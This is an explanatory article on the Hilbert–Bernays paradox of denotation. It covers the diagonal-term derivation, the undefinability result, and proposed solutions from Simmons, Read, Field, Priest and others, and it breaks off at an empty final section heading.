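# The Hilbert–Bernays paradox: a term that denotes its own denotation plus one

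## The argument and its origin in Hilbert and Bernays

The Hilbert–Bernays paradox is an argument in logic and the philosophy of language that derives an equation no number satisfies, n = n + 1, from simple principles about what expressions stand for. The German mathematician David Hilbert and his Swiss collaborator Paul Bernays published the argument in 1939 in the second volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik* ("Foundations of Mathematics"). They used it to prove that a consistent formal theory of sufficient strength cannot contain a function that gives the denotation of each of its own terms. Philosophers took little notice of the argument for decades and have only fairly recently begun to treat it as a paradox in its own right.

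A term is an expression that purports to pick out an object, and its denotation is the object it picks out. For example, "2 + 3" denotes 5, and "the least prime" denotes 2. Let t be the term "the denotation of 't', plus one", and suppose t denotes a number n. Then "the denotation of 't'" picks out n, so the whole expression, which is t, picks out n + 1. So t denotes both n and n + 1. Since a term denotes at most one thing, n = n + 1, and subtracting n from both sides gives 0 = 1.

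The formal version of the argument replaces two assumptions in this sketch. The sketch stipulates a term that contains its own name, which may seem no more legitimate than stipulating a number x equal to x + 1. The formal version instead builds t out of ordinary arithmetic. The sketch also assumes that t denotes something, though it may denote nothing. The formal version derives the claim that t has a denotation from principles that look harmless.

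The principle that does most of the work is the denotation schema. Write ⟨t⟩ for a name of the expression t, and D(⟨t⟩, y) for "the term t denotes y". The schema is then

D(⟨t⟩, y) if and only if t = y.

In *Reference and paradox*, Simmons gives a simple instance of the schema: "3²" denotes 9 if and only if 3² = 9. The expression 3² is mentioned on the left and used on the right. Simmons calls the schema an exact analogue of the better-known schema for truth, which has the instance "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. If every term has exactly one denotation, a function d can replace the relation D, and the schema shortens to d(⟨t⟩) = t.

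The schema implies that every term it applies to denotes exactly one thing, which is more than its seemingly unobjectionable instances suggest. Such a term denotes at most one thing because if t denotes both a and b, then t = a and t = b, so a = b. It denotes at least one thing because t = t, so by the schema t denotes t.

### The diagonal term

No term can contain its own quotation, because the quotation of an expression is longer than the expression. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel found a way round this in 1931. He assigned every expression of a formal language a number, called its code, so that statements about expressions became statements about numbers. Let ⟨t⟩ be the numeral for the code of t. Under the usual codings, this numeral is still too long to fit inside t, but t can contain a short description of how to calculate it.

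The recipe uses the diagonal function δ. Given the code of an expression with a free variable x, δ replaces x with the numeral for that code and returns the code of the result. For example, if the term "x + 2" had the code 57, δ(57) would be the code of the term "57 + 2".

Let f be any function for which the language has a symbol. Priest (2017), in *What If?*, gives the construction in a footnote:

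1. Let s be the term f(δ(x)), which still contains the variable x.
2. Let t be the term f(δ(⟨s⟩)), which comes from s when the numeral for the code of s replaces x.
3. By the definition of δ, the value of δ(⟨s⟩) is the code of the expression that results from putting ⟨s⟩ for x in s. That expression is t. So δ(⟨s⟩) = ⟨t⟩.
4. Apply f to both sides: f(δ(⟨s⟩)) = f(⟨t⟩). The left side is the term t, so t = f(⟨t⟩).

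To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that f(δ(x)) has the code 1000 and that the term t, which is f(δ(1000)), has the code 5000. To compute δ(1000), we take the expression with code 1000, replace its variable with the numeral 1000, and find the code of the result. The result is f(δ(1000)), which is t, so δ(1000) is 5000. The value of t is therefore f(5000), the value of f at t's own code, even though the only numeral in t is 1000. This self-reference follows from the arithmetic of the coding, without any circular stipulation.

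The construction needs a symbol for δ, or some way of making one, and the usual language of arithmetic has neither. Its only function symbols stand for successor ("plus one"), addition and multiplication. Every term with one variable in that language therefore amounts to a polynomial such as x² + 3x + 1. But δ grows faster than any polynomial, because the standard numeral for n consists of a zero and n successor symbols, and under the usual codings an expression that long has a code exponentially large in n. Priest points out the corresponding limit for sentences. With only those function symbols, one can find a sentence *equivalent* to a statement about its own code, but no sentence that *is* such a statement. The language has a formula expressing that y is the diagonalisation of x, but no way to turn that formula into a term. To get such a term, one can add symbols for δ and functions like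 it, or an operator that forms terms from formulas, such as "the least y such that", and Hilbert and Bernays had both.

### The derivation

If f(x) is d(x) + 1, where d is the denotation function, then the term s is d(δ(x)) + 1 and the term t is d(δ(⟨s⟩)) + 1. The derivation of the contradiction is six lines long.

1. t = d(δ(⟨s⟩)) + 1, by the law of identity, since both sides are the same term.
2. δ(⟨s⟩) = ⟨t⟩, by calculation.
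3. t = d(⟨t⟩) + 1, from lines 1 and 2 by the substitutivity of identicals, the rule that if a = b then whatever holds of a holds of b.
4. d(⟨t⟩) = t, by the denotation schema.
5. t = t + 1, from lines 3 and 4, again by the substitutivity of identicals.
6. 0 = 1, by cancelling t, which the laws of addition for natural numbers allow.

The argument no longer contains the word "suppose". No line is an assumption made for the sake of argument, and none relies on excluded middle, the law that for every sentence A, either A or not-A.

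One assumption does hide in the notation. To write d as a function symbol is to take for granted that d has a value at every code, and so that t has a denotation. Priest gives a version that brings this into the open by using the relation D together with Hilbert's epsilon term εyA, "a y such that A". An epsilon term picks out something that satisfies A if anything does. The rule that governs it, which Priest calls the Description Principle, permits the step from "something satisfies A" to "εyA satisfies A". Diagonalisation supplies a term t such that

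t = f(εyD(⟨t⟩, y)),

so that, with "plus one" for f, t amounts to "a thing that 't' denotes, plus one". The derivation then runs:

1. t = t, by the law of identity.
2. D(⟨t⟩, t), by the denotation schema and detachment, the inference from A and "if A then B" to B.
3. Something is such that t denotes it, by generalising from line 2.
4. D(⟨t⟩, εyD(⟨t⟩, y)), by the Description Principle.
5. t = εyD(⟨t⟩, y), by the denotation schema and detachment once more.
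6. t = f(t), by substituting line 5 into the equation for t.

Line 3 is the claim that t denotes something, and it follows from t = t and the schema alone. So anyone who replies that t is an empty term, like "the largest prime", has to say which of the first three lines fails.

The last line holds whatever f is, and for many functions it leads to no contradiction. If f doubles its argument, then t = 2t, so t is 0. A contradiction arises only if f has no fixed point, that is, no x for which f(x) = x. The successor function has no fixed point among the natural numbers, but it can have one in a larger domain. Set theorists work with infinite numbers, some of which do not change when one adds 1. So one might add to the domain an object ∞ with ∞ + 1 = ∞, and say that t denotes ∞. Line 5 of the first derivation, t = t + 1, would then be true, and the cancellation in line 6 would be invalid for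 ∞.

Priest's own choice of f rules out this way out, although he does not present it for that purpose. He uses the "zero function" ζ, with ζ(0) = 1 and ζ(n) = 0 for every n above 0. The general result gives t = ζ(t). If t is 0, then ζ(t) is 1, so 0 = 1. If t is above 0, then ζ(t) is 0, so t is 0, and again 0 = 1. Adding an infinite number to the domain does not help, because ∞ is above 0 and so ζ(∞) = 0, which is not ∞. No other addition would help either, provided that ζ still takes the value 0 everywhere except at 0, because only its values, 0 and 1, could be fixed points, and ζ swaps them. The ζ version has the small disadvantage that it must divide into cases, t = 0 or t above 0, while the successor version does not. For natural numbers this division is a theorem of arithmetic that even critics of excluded middle normally accept, but it is less clear whether they should accept it for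 a term as odd as t.

### What Hilbert and Bernays proved

Hilbert and Bernays presented the argument in the run-up to their account of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. They worked in a theory of arithmetic they called F, which Dean describes in *Incompleteness via paradox and completeness*. F has defining equations for enough primitive recursive functions to code expressions. Primitive recursive functions are built up from zero and successor by composition and by recursions in which the value at n + 1 comes from the value at n. Addition, multiplication, exponentiation and δ are examples. F also has a least-number operator μ, where μxA denotes the least number that satisfies A or, by convention, 0 if no number does. Hilbert and Bernays never fully listed the axioms of F. Dean thinks it reasonable to read F as ordinary first-order arithmetic with extra defined vocabulary, which would mean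 that the additions yield no new theorems in the old vocabulary. If so, the paradox does not come from any unusual strength in the theory.

Hilbert and Bernays argue by reductio. They assume that some function d (which they write as a Gothic e) is definable in F and provably satisfies d(⟨t⟩) = t for every closed term t of F (a term without free variables), including those that contain μ. The diagonal term t for d(x) + 1 is one of these closed terms, so F proves t = t + 1 and is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no such function.

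The proof also gives, for each candidate d, an explicit term t whose value d gets wrong by exactly 1. F proves t = d(⟨t⟩) + 1, since this equation depends only on the coding and the logic of identity. For example, if d is the function that gives 0 for everything, t has the value 1.

On this reading, the result shows only a limit on what a theory can define, and no paradox remains. Every closed term of F still has a value under the standard interpretation, and the function that assigns those values exists, but F cannot define it. Priest (1997), in *On a Paradox of Hilbert and Bernays*, compares their interpretation to the standard one of Tarski's theorem, according to which a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences. He argues that their interpretation is inadequate.

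Hilbert and Bernays likened the argument to a paradox that the French mathematician Jules Richard published in 1905. Richard's paradox starts with a list, in some order, of all the phrases of a language that denote decimals between 0 and 1. One phrase defines a decimal whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth number on the list. This phrase is also in the language, so it is on the list, say at place k, and the kth digit of the number it denotes has to differ from itself. Much as Richard's phrase takes the denotation of whatever stands at its own place in the list and alters a digit, t takes the denotation of whatever has its own code and adds 1.

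Paradoxes of this family were familiar in Hilbert's circle. Dean notes that Hilbert's lectures of 1917–18 already contained a relative of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables", a phrase of eighteen syllables. Simmons objects to the usual name for the group, "paradoxes of definability", because they depend on denotation and not on definition in any ordinary sense. The 1939 argument is a clearer example of this than most, since it does not need to count syllables or list phrases.

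It also had a forerunner in the first volume of the *Grundlagen*, from 1934, where Hilbert and Bernays showed that the denotation function for primitive recursive terms is not itself primitive recursive. Let φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on be a list of all primitive recursive functions of one variable, ordered by their definitions, and let χ(a, n) = φₙ(a), the value of the nth function at a. Suppose χ were primitive recursive. Then χ(a, a) + 1 would be a primitive recursive function of a, and would therefore appear on the list as φₖ for some k. Its value at k gives

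φₖ(k) = χ(k, k) + 1 = φₖ(k) + 1,

which is impossible. A primitive recursive denotation function would yield χ immediately: from n and a one can calculate the code of the term "φₙ(a)" by primitive recursive means, and the denotation function would turn this code into the value. So there is no such denotation function either.

The 1934 result is not considered paradoxical. The function χ is computable, since one can look up the nth definition and work out its value at a, but it is not in the class of functions that it evaluates. A theory like F can define χ and prove the denotation schema for each primitive recursive term. The diagonal term built from χ causes no contradiction there, because it is not a primitive recursive term and so the schema does not cover it. In the 1939 version, the schema covers every closed term of F, including any term that contains d, so it also covers the diagonal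 term.

Dean uses this continuity to qualify the tendency of later writers, including Priest, to treat the denotation argument as an antinomy of its own kind. Hilbert and Bernays had themselves noted its similarity to their earlier proof. Dean seems right about the mathematics, since both arguments evaluate on the diagonal and then add 1. The philosophical difficulty is that, although one can keep a function out of a formal theory, English already contains the word "denotation", and the word apparently applies to English terms.

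The logician Hao Wang later used the paradox to prove an incompleteness theorem. Wang (1955), in *Undecidable sentences generated by semantic paradoxes*, starts from Bernays's result that elementary number theory, once supplemented with a sentence expressing the consistency of a set theory S, proves arithmetical translations of all the theorems of S. Second-order arithmetic, which quantifies over sets of numbers as well as numbers, can define the denotation function for the terms of first-order arithmetic, including those formed with μ. Dean explains how Wang combined this definition with Bernays's result to obtain the proof.

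## Solutions that restrict or reinterpret denotation

The orthodox response to the paradoxes of denotation generalizes the step that Wang used, so that the denotation function of a language always belongs to a richer language.

### The hierarchy of languages

Let L₀ be a language with no word for denotation. A richer language L₁ contains everything in L₀ and adds a function d₀, which gives the denotation of each term of L₀. The denotation function for L₁, d₁, belongs to a still richer language L₂, and so on without end. Alfred Tarski used the same arrangement for truth in formal languages in the 1930s. A series of schemas replaces the single denotation schema. The first schema, d₀(⟨t⟩) = t, holds only for terms t of L₀.

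Given the usual coding functions, L₁ still has a diagonal term t for which t = d₀(⟨t⟩) + 1, so the first three lines of the derivation hold. The fourth line, d₀(⟨t⟩) = t, fails because t contains d₀ and so is not a term of L₀. The term t can still denote a number. If d₀ takes the value 0, by convention, at every number that is not the code of an L₀ term, then t has the value 0 + 1 = 1, and d₁(⟨t⟩) = 1.

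Distinguishing levels of language is hard to fault as a solution for formal theories, given what Hilbert and Bernays proved, but it is harder to defend for English. The historian of logic Jean van Heijenoort wrote that Richard's paradox "is generally considered solved by the distinction of language levels". Simmons quotes this remark as the closest thing to an orthodox view, but rejects it because English has one word "denotes", not infinitely many. Tarski himself doubted that everyday language would still be natural if it were divided into levels.

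A defender of levels can accept that there is only one word. Tyler Burge and Michael Glanzberg have proposed hierarchies for truth in which the context of an utterance fixes the level, much as it fixes whom "I" picks out. But Simmons, in a draft book chapter, *Singularities*, raises two further objections that also apply to the contextual versions. One is that some statements have no suitable level. If someone says that every English expression either denotes a number or does not, any choice of level makes the claim less general than the speaker intended.

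The other objection is that levels exclude far too much. "The only even prime" is at level 0, and "the number denoted by 'the only even prime'" is at level 1. The word "denotes" at level 1 applies only to phrases at level 0, which excludes endless harmless phrases at higher levels. Gödel had made a similar complaint about Bertrand Russell's theory of types, under which each concept is meaningful only for "an infinitely small portion of all objects".

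The hierarchy also gives rise to new paradoxes. One comes from the phrase "the number this phrase denotes at some level, plus one, or simply 1 if it denotes none at any level". If it denotes n at some level, then n = n + 1. If it denotes nothing at any level, then it describes 1, and so it denotes 1 at whatever level it belongs to. Defenders of the hierarchy reply that none of its languages contains the unrestricted words "at some level". In *Revenge and Context*, Simmons considers a similar phrase, "the least ordinal not denoted by an expression at any level" (ordinals extend the counting numbers into the infinite). He argues that defenders must either forbid talk of all levels, which is needed to explain the theory, or move such talk to a further language, where the same problem arises.

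### The board in room 213

Simmons's own theory starts from an example. I write three expressions on a board: "pi", "six" and "the sum of the numbers denoted by expressions on the board in room 213". I believe that room 213 is a colleague's office next door, but I am in fact standing in it. Call the third expression P, and suppose it denotes a number k. Then

k = π + 6 + k,

which would make π + 6 equal to 0. So P does not denote a number.

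If P denotes no number, then "pi" and "six" are the only expressions on the board that do. So π + 6 is the sum of the numbers denoted by expressions on the board in room 213. That last sentence contains the words of P, and this time they seem to denote π + 6. Call this second occurrence P*. We can also apply the same conclusion to P itself, since its words describe the same sum. But if P denotes π + 6, the sum should include it and come to 2π + 12, which is a contradiction.

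Simmons thinks that this reasoning is valid up to the conclusion that P denotes π + 6, and that a theory of denotation should explain why. Most people who try to solve the paradox would stop the reasoning earlier. P and P* consist of the same words with the same meanings, so Simmons looks for the difference in their contexts. He borrows Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's idea that a context includes whatever the speakers take for granted at that stage of a conversation. In Lewis's example, "France is hexagonal" is true enough if the speakers are relaxed about shapes, and false if someone has just insisted on precision. Similarly, once the speakers have established that P fails to denote, they take this for granted, and the context becomes what Simmons calls *reflective* with respect to P.

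"Denotes" is the word that he takes to be sensitive to this change. Write "denotesᵢ" for the word as used in the initial context and "denotesᵣ" for the word as used in the reflective one. There are then two schemas for P:

- P denotesᵢ k if and only if k is the sum of the numbers that expressions on the board denoteᵢ.
- P denotesᵣ k if and only if k is the sum of the numbers that expressions on the board denoteᵢ.

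The right-hand sides of the two schemas are identical. The i-schema is inconsistent when applied to P: if P denotesᵢ a number k, then k = π + 6 + k, and if it does not denoteᵢ a number, the sum is π + 6 and the schema implies that P denotesᵢ π + 6. The r-schema is consistent and implies that P denotesᵣ π + 6. The "denotes" inside P keeps its subscript i throughout, because the sum is π + 6 only because P does not denoteᵢ anything. So the fact that P denotesᵣ π + 6 adds nothing to the sum, and the final contradiction does not follow.

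Simmons uses denotation trees to tell in general which phrases fail. The phrase goes at the top of the tree, with a label for the schema used to assess it. The next row contains the phrases whose denotations we need first, the row after that contains the phrases those depend on, and so on. For P under the i-schema, the second row has "pi", "six" and P itself, again under the i-schema. This second occurrence of P needs a third row with the same three entries, and the tree never ends. Because the entry at the top repeats down an infinite branch, P is pathological in the initial context.

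The tree for P* has the same words at the top, but under the r-schema. Below them, P appears under the i-schema and repeats forever, but the top entry never recurs. P* is therefore not part of P's circularity. We can cut off the infinite branch, leaving "pi" and "six", and the numbers they denote add up to π + 6.

### Minimal restriction

Simmons uses a principle he calls Minimality to determine what "denotesᵢ" leaves out besides P. Under this principle, a use of "denotes" is restricted only when there is reason to restrict it. A phrase that a given use has to exclude is a *singularity* of that use. The term recalls Gödel's suggestion that concepts might apply everywhere except at certain singular points, so that a paradox would resemble division by zero.

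Suppose that someone in another building says that "the square of 1" denotes 1. On the hierarchical view, this use of "denotes" applies only to phrases at the bottom level. Under Minimality it also applies to P, because the remark does not involve the speaker in P's circularity. Now suppose that this person, who has never seen the board, utters the words of P. The phrase then denotes the sum of the values of all three expressions on the board, including the value π + 6 that P has when assessed from outside its original context, so it denotes 2π + 12. The same words denote nothing by the standards of their original context, and π + 6 when someone repeats them in light of that failure.

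In a hierarchy, a higher-level predicate would apply to everything that the lower one does. Simmons shows that "denotesᵣ" is not related to "denotesᵢ" in this way by constructing a singularity for "denotesᵣ" as well. A speaker who has concluded that P* denotes π + 6 could go on to mention the number denoted by P*, the number denoted by "six", and "the sum of the numbers denoted by phrases in this sentence". Call this last phrase Q. Q is circular, so it does not denoteᵣ anything. But Q need not be excluded from the original use of "denotes", and it denotesᵢ the sum of the other two numbers, π + 12. So P denotesᵣ a number but does not denoteᵢ one, and the reverse holds for Q.

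Minimality alone could lead to an arbitrary choice between phrases. Suppose Fran utters a phrase for the sum of one, two and the number Grace's phrase denotes, while Grace utters a phrase for the sum of one, two and the number Fran's phrase denotes. Declaring only one phrase pathological would restrict "denotes" less than declaring both pathological, but there is no reason to choose one over the other. Simmons therefore adds a principle of Symmetry, under which both phrases are pathological. If Hugo, who is outside the loop, then says "the number denoted by Fran's utterance", his phrase denotes 3, since Grace's phrase contributes nothing to the value of Fran's.

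In a note, Simmons gives the Hilbert–Bernays term t as "the successor of the integer denoted by this phrase", and calls it more tightly self-referential than his own example, P. It is pathological for the same reason as P, but reflection is less help in finding a number for it, because a sum can omit a phrase that denotes nothing, whereas "plus one" needs a number to add to. *Singularities* allows for such cases. If the only sentence on a board is "The number denoted by the first eleven words on the board is irrational", then its first eleven words fail to denote, and knowing this does not help us find a number for them.

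The formal version of t has a value if we build it with Hilbert and Bernays's operator μ, as "the least number that 't' denotesᵢ, plus one". Since t does not denoteᵢ anything, μ gives 0 by convention, so t has the value 1 and denotesᵣ 1. The fourth line of the derivation fails, as it did on the hierarchical view, where t also has the value 1. The two theories therefore differ very little on this term, and the case for Simmons's theory depends on how many other phrases each theory excludes.

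His theory also raises a problem for anyone who holds that the denotation schema is all there is to denotation. On that view, one could define "denotes" for a language with a long list: x denotes n if x is "e₁" and e₁ = n, or x is "e₂" and e₂ = n, and so on through every term. But the "denotes" inside P cannot be defined this way, because the entry for P would bring back the contradiction. We also cannot dismiss P as meaningless, because it denotesᵣ π + 6.

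### Paradoxes without a circle

P and t both depend on their own denotations. To show that this is not essential, Simmons constructs an infinite list of phrases in which each concerns only later ones:

- D₁: 1 + max(D₂, D₃, D₄, …)
- D₂: 1 + max(D₃, D₄, D₅, …)
- D₃: 1 + max(D₄, D₅, D₆, …)

and so on. Here "max" stands for the largest positive integer that any of the listed phrases denotes. It is 0 if none of them denotes a positive integer, and the first infinite ordinal, ω, if they denote infinitely many different ones.

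Suppose some phrase on the list denotes a positive integer, say 5. Then the maximum for the later phrases is 4, so one of those denotes 4. By the same reasoning, a still later phrase denotes 3, another 2, and another 1. For the phrase that denotes 1, the maximum is 0, so no phrase after it denotes a positive integer. But then nothing after the very next phrase denotes a positive integer either, so its maximum is also 0 and it denotes 1, which is a contradiction. The argument works for any starting number, so no phrase on the list denotes a positive integer. But then every maximum is 0, so every phrase denotes 1, which is again a contradiction.

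The theory handles this much as it handles P. No phrase on the list denotesᵢ anything, and on reflection each denotesᵣ 1. Simmons extends the example in another draft chapter, *The theory at work*. If all the phrases denote 1, then max(D₂, D₃, …) is 1, and 1 + max(D₂, D₃, …) is 2. This looks like D₁ again, which would now denote both 1 and 2. He replies that "max" abbreviates a longer expression containing "denotes", and that this word has shifted again. The phrase with the value 2 is a new occurrence of the same words, made in a context where the speakers already know the reflective values. This process has no obvious end, and his formal theory uses ordinals to track how many rounds of reflection a phrase requires. So a kind of level returns, but it ranks phrases by how we evaluate them and does not limit what "denotes" applies to.

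Uzquiano's *An infinitary paradox of denotation* (2004) reaches a similar result with an infinite queue outside a hotel. Each person wants the lowest room number that nobody further back has chosen, and so uses the description "the least natural number not denoted by any later description in the queue". Suppose everyone succeeds in picking out a number. When someone takes the lowest number still free, that number and all lower ones are unavailable to the person in front, whose number must therefore be higher. The numbers would then decrease forever along the queue, which is impossible for natural numbers, so at least one person fails to pick out a number.

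Yet it seems that nobody can fail to have a number. If no one behind you has one, your description denotes 0. If someone does, and the nearest such person has the number m, then all the numbers up to and including m are taken and m + 1 is free, so your description denotes m + 1.

Uzquiano claims only that his paradox avoids self-reference if Stephen Yablo's does. Yablo's paradox, published in 1993, is an infinite sequence of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. Priest and the logician Jc Beall have argued that it is circular, and Uzquiano expects their arguments to apply to his paradox too, because which descriptions each description is about depends on its own position in the sequence. Leitgeb (2002), in *What is a Self-Referential Sentence?*, observes that this debate has been about which sentences count as self-referential, not what the term means. Whatever the outcome,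 a ban on phrases that mention themselves would not be enough, since no phrase in either sequence does so explicitly.

### "Denotes in some context"

Simmons's theory relies on the notion of a context, so one can try to use this notion to raise a problem for it. An example is the phrase "the number this phrase denotes in some context, plus one, or simply 1 if there is no such number". This is the same phrase that caused a problem for the hierarchy, with contexts in place of levels.

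He replies by distinguishing two languages, a response that *Revenge and Context* works out for truth and extends to denotation. L is the part of English that the theory describes, with its context-sensitive "denotes". T is the language in which he states the theory, and it has no context-sensitive words. "Denotes in some context" is an expression of T, short for "is a phrase of L that denotes something in some context". The troublesome phrase therefore belongs to T and not to L, so it does not denote anything in the sense it mentions. This makes its value 1, and no contradiction follows.

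Simmons denies that T is simply one level above L in a Tarskian hierarchy, for two reasons. First, a higher language in Tarski's sense must be able to translate the lower one, and T cannot translate a context-sensitive word, just as a scientific theory of the word "I" need not contain the word "I". Second, the ordinary English "denotes" applies to phrases of T, and of any language richer than T, so long as they are not singularities. He accepts that T cannot contain its own denotation predicate and that a hierarchy of languages therefore rises above T, but he thinks the ordinary word covers all of them.

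The reply does keep "denotes" as a single predicate. Its weakness is that it must exclude "denotes in some context" from the English that the theory describes, even though the phrase is English and anyone who has followed the board example can understand it. Simmons makes much the same objection to Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which cannot express some of the notions used to explain it. The comparison with "I" does not fully answer the objection, because we can say in English that "I" refers to different people in different contexts.

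### Read's multiple meanings

Stephen Read, a logician at St Andrews, looks for the fault in what a paradoxical expression means. He defends a solution to the paradoxes of truth that Thomas Bradwardine devised at Oxford in the early 1320s. Priest holds that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution, and he challenged Bradwardine's supporters to extend this solution to denotation. In *Denotation, Paradox and Multiple Meanings* (2020), Read responds by adapting Bradwardine's principles about the truth and signification of propositions to the denotation and signification of descriptive phrases. He uses the adapted principles to give a "multiple-meanings" solution to the paradoxes of denotation. The chapter's keywords include the Hilbert–Bernays paradox.

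The original principles concern sentences. Read (2015), in *Truth, Signification and Paradox*, identifies two: a proposition is true only if things are wholly as it signifies, and signification is closed under consequence, so that a proposition also signifies whatever follows from what it signifies. Slater (2011), in *Translatable Self-Reference*, sets out Read's definitions in symbols. With Sig(s, A) for "s signifies that A", they amount to this:

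- s is true if and only if s signifies something, and A holds for every A such that Sig(s, A).
- s is false if and only if Sig(s, A) for some A that does not hold.

Let F be a sentence that signifies that F is false and φ, where φ stands for anything else F signifies. If F is false, then some part of what it signifies does not hold, so either F is not false or φ does not hold. Hence, if F is false and φ holds, F is not false but true. This means that "F is true" follows from what F signifies, and by closure F signifies that too. F now signifies both that it is false and that it is true. These cannot both hold, so F is false. It does not follow that F is true, because its own falsity is only part of what it signifies.

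An obvious way to try to build a new paradox from signification itself is to use a sentence C that signifies that things are not wholly as C signifies. By the same argument, C also signifies that things *are* as it signifies, so C is false too.

The closure principle is more vulnerable. If signification is closed under every entailment, anyone who utters a simple sentence has signified all its logical consequences, including ones nobody has thought of. Read concedes in *Signification, closure* that this appears too strong, and compares it to the assumption that people know everything that follows from what they know. He proposes a narrower principle, modelled on how we report what others have said, where we can replace one name with another for the same thing. Any such restriction must still allow the step by which F comes to signify its own truth, since the solution depends on it. Read concludes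 that we can solve the semantic paradoxes without revising logic.

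## Solutions that keep the denotation schema

One can also keep the denotation schema and either change the logic or drop the assumption that t denotes exactly one thing. The simplest such proposal is that t denotes nothing.

### A term that denotes nothing

"The largest prime" denotes nothing, so "the largest prime, plus one" denotes nothing, because there is no number to add 1 to. The term t could also be empty. If it is, then "the denotation of 't'" is empty, and so is "the denotation of 't', plus one". That last expression is t, so the hypothesis that t is empty is at least stable.

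Classical logic rules out this view because it assigns an object to every term. Free logics drop this requirement. In a free logic, we can infer "something is F" from "t is F", or "t is F" from "everything is F", only if t denotes something. A defender of empty terms can then read the denotation schema as a claim about every object y: D(⟨t⟩, y) if and only if t = y. If t is empty, both sides are false for every y, so the schema holds.

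To see where the epsilon-term derivation stops, write e for εyD(⟨t⟩, y), "a thing that 't' denotes", so that t = f(e).

1. t = t. Free logics differ about this line. Some count every identity with an empty term as false, and others keep t = t as a law.
2. D(⟨t⟩, t). Even if t = t is true, this line puts t in place of y in the schema, which we may do only if t denotes something.
3. Something is such that t denotes it. This generalises from line 2 and needs the same assurance.
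4. D(⟨t⟩, e). The Description Principle gives us this line only if line 3 is true.
5. t = e, from line 4.
6. t = f(t), from line 5.

In some free logics, line 6 is true when both sides are empty. This does not lead to a contradiction, because the law that lets us cancel t from t = t + 1 applies only to numbers, and an empty t does not denote one.

In *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008), the philosopher Hartry Field holds that t has no denotation. He responds to the liar sentence ("This sentence is not true") by rejecting excluded middle. The Hilbert–Bernays argument doesn't use excluded middle, so to block it he also needs the claim that t has no denotation.

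His logic becomes useful when we change the term slightly. Let u be "the denotation of 'u', plus one, or 0 if 'u' denotes nothing". As with the similar phrase about levels, a contradiction follows both if u denotes something and if it denotes nothing. Anyone who accepts excluded middle must accept that one of these cases holds. Without excluded middle, one can refuse to assert either, but one must also give up the inference from "A leads to a contradiction" to "not-A". Otherwise, the contradiction in the first case would prove that u denotes nothing. So on this view t is empty, but we should not say whether u is, even though the two terms are very similar.

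### Can we make every epsilon term denote?

Priest objects that we can arrange for every epsilon term to have a denotation, as Hilbert did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epsilon Calculi*, Hilbert introduced epsilon terms in the 1920s partly to define "some" and "all". "Something is A" becomes "εxA is A". Even if nothing is A, εxA has to denote some object, no matter which, because "εxA is A" should then be false.

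Suppose we let every epsilon term whose condition nothing satisfies denote 0, and let f be the zero function ζ. If t denotes nothing, then e is 0 and t denotes ζ(0), which is 1, contradicting the assumption.

The defender of empty terms can rightly reply that no interpretation can give every epsilon term exactly one denotation while D obeys the schema. Suppose that t has exactly one value, v, and that the schema holds. Then v is the only thing that satisfies "t denotes y", so e also has the value v, and t has the value f(v). This requires v = f(v), which is impossible if f is ζ. Hilbert's convention causes no problem in a language without its own denotation predicate, but the dispute is over whether we can keep it after adding one.

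Priest (2019), in *Berry’s Paradox... Again*, explains how to extend an interpretation of a language to cover epsilon terms. A choice function picks an object that satisfies the term's condition, if there is one. If there is none, Priest lets the term either denote some fixed object or be undefined, "depending on how one wants to treat the other case".

Field has also attacked the Description Principle as it applies to "the least number such that". Let B be any sentence, and take the description "the least number x such that either x = 1, or x = 0 and B". The number 1 meets this condition, so by the principle the description picks out a number that meets it, which must be 0 or 1. If it is 0, then B. If it is 1, then 0 does not meet the condition, so not-B. The principle therefore yields "B or not-B", which is excluded middle. Field concludes that anyone who rejects excluded middle should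 also reject the principle.

Priest answers that the step to not-B begs the question. If B is neither true nor false, then 1 can be the least number of which the condition is true even though the condition is not false of 0. Field could reply that "least" ought to mean that the condition is false of all smaller numbers. But Priest also answers that an epsilon term can pick out *any* number that meets the condition, so its picking out 1 implies nothing about 0. This second answer is enough here because the derivation uses epsilon terms. Field's argument therefore gives no reason to reject line 4, and the case for empty terms rests on the lines before it.

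Allowing terms to denote nothing helps less with Berry's paradox, because a counting argument ensures that the term in question denotes something, whatever the convention about empty terms. In Priest's formal version, there are finitely many terms of at most 1,000 symbols, and each denotes at most one number, so there is a number that none of them denotes. Let "τ" be a term for "a number that no such term denotes". Something satisfies this description, so by the Description Principle no term of at most 1,000 symbols denotes τ. But "τ" is such a term, and by the schema it denotes τ.

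This is one reason why Priest thinks that gaps cannot be the general solution. Bolander (2006), in *An introduction to Bolander, Hendricks, Pedersen (eds.): Self-Reference*, summarises Priest's argument that neither Tarski's hierarchy nor Kripke's truth-value gaps solve all the paradoxes of denotation. Ross Brady, who has debated Berry's paradox with Priest since the 1980s, disagrees. In *The Law of Excluded Middle and Berry’s Paradox... Finally*, Brady (2024) argues that the derivation of Berry's paradox does use excluded middle, because it infers that a short expression does not denote a certain number from the failure to prove that it does. This objection does not apply to t, because no line of the epsilon-term derivation contains a negation.

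### Objects that do not exist

The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong held that some objects, such as the golden mountain, do not exist. On some versions of Meinongianism, every description denotes an object, whether or not that object exists. "The largest prime" then denotes a non-existent object, and t must also denote something.

If ζ takes the value 0 at non-existent objects too, it rules out the proposal that t denotes a non-existent object o for which o + 1 = o, just as it ruled out an infinite number. In his 1997 paper, Priest argues that the Hilbert–Bernays result refutes certain versions of Meinongianism. He also argues that it poses new problems for classical logic, and that dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, solves them. Classical logic doesn't need non-existent objects, but it is vulnerable for much the same reason as the Meinongian view, because it too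 gives every term exactly one denotation.

Priest is himself a Meinongian of a different kind. In *Towards Non-Being* (2005), he uses non-existent objects and impossible worlds to explain verbs such as "fears" and "imagines". *Against Graham Priest on Modal Meinongianism* (Hamtaii, Hodjati and Nabavi 2023) describes his underlying principle that, for every condition we can express, some object satisfies it in the actual world or another. So "the largest prime" can pick out an object that is the largest prime only in other worlds.

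They argue that this principle may still lead to the same kind of trouble as the unrestricted one, because information can pass between worlds in Priest's logic. Either way, it does not block the Hilbert–Bernays argument. It weakens what we can infer when nothing in the actual world satisfies a description. But if every term denotes, the first three lines show that something in the actual world satisfies "t denotes y", so the Description Principle applies as usual.

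### Several denotations

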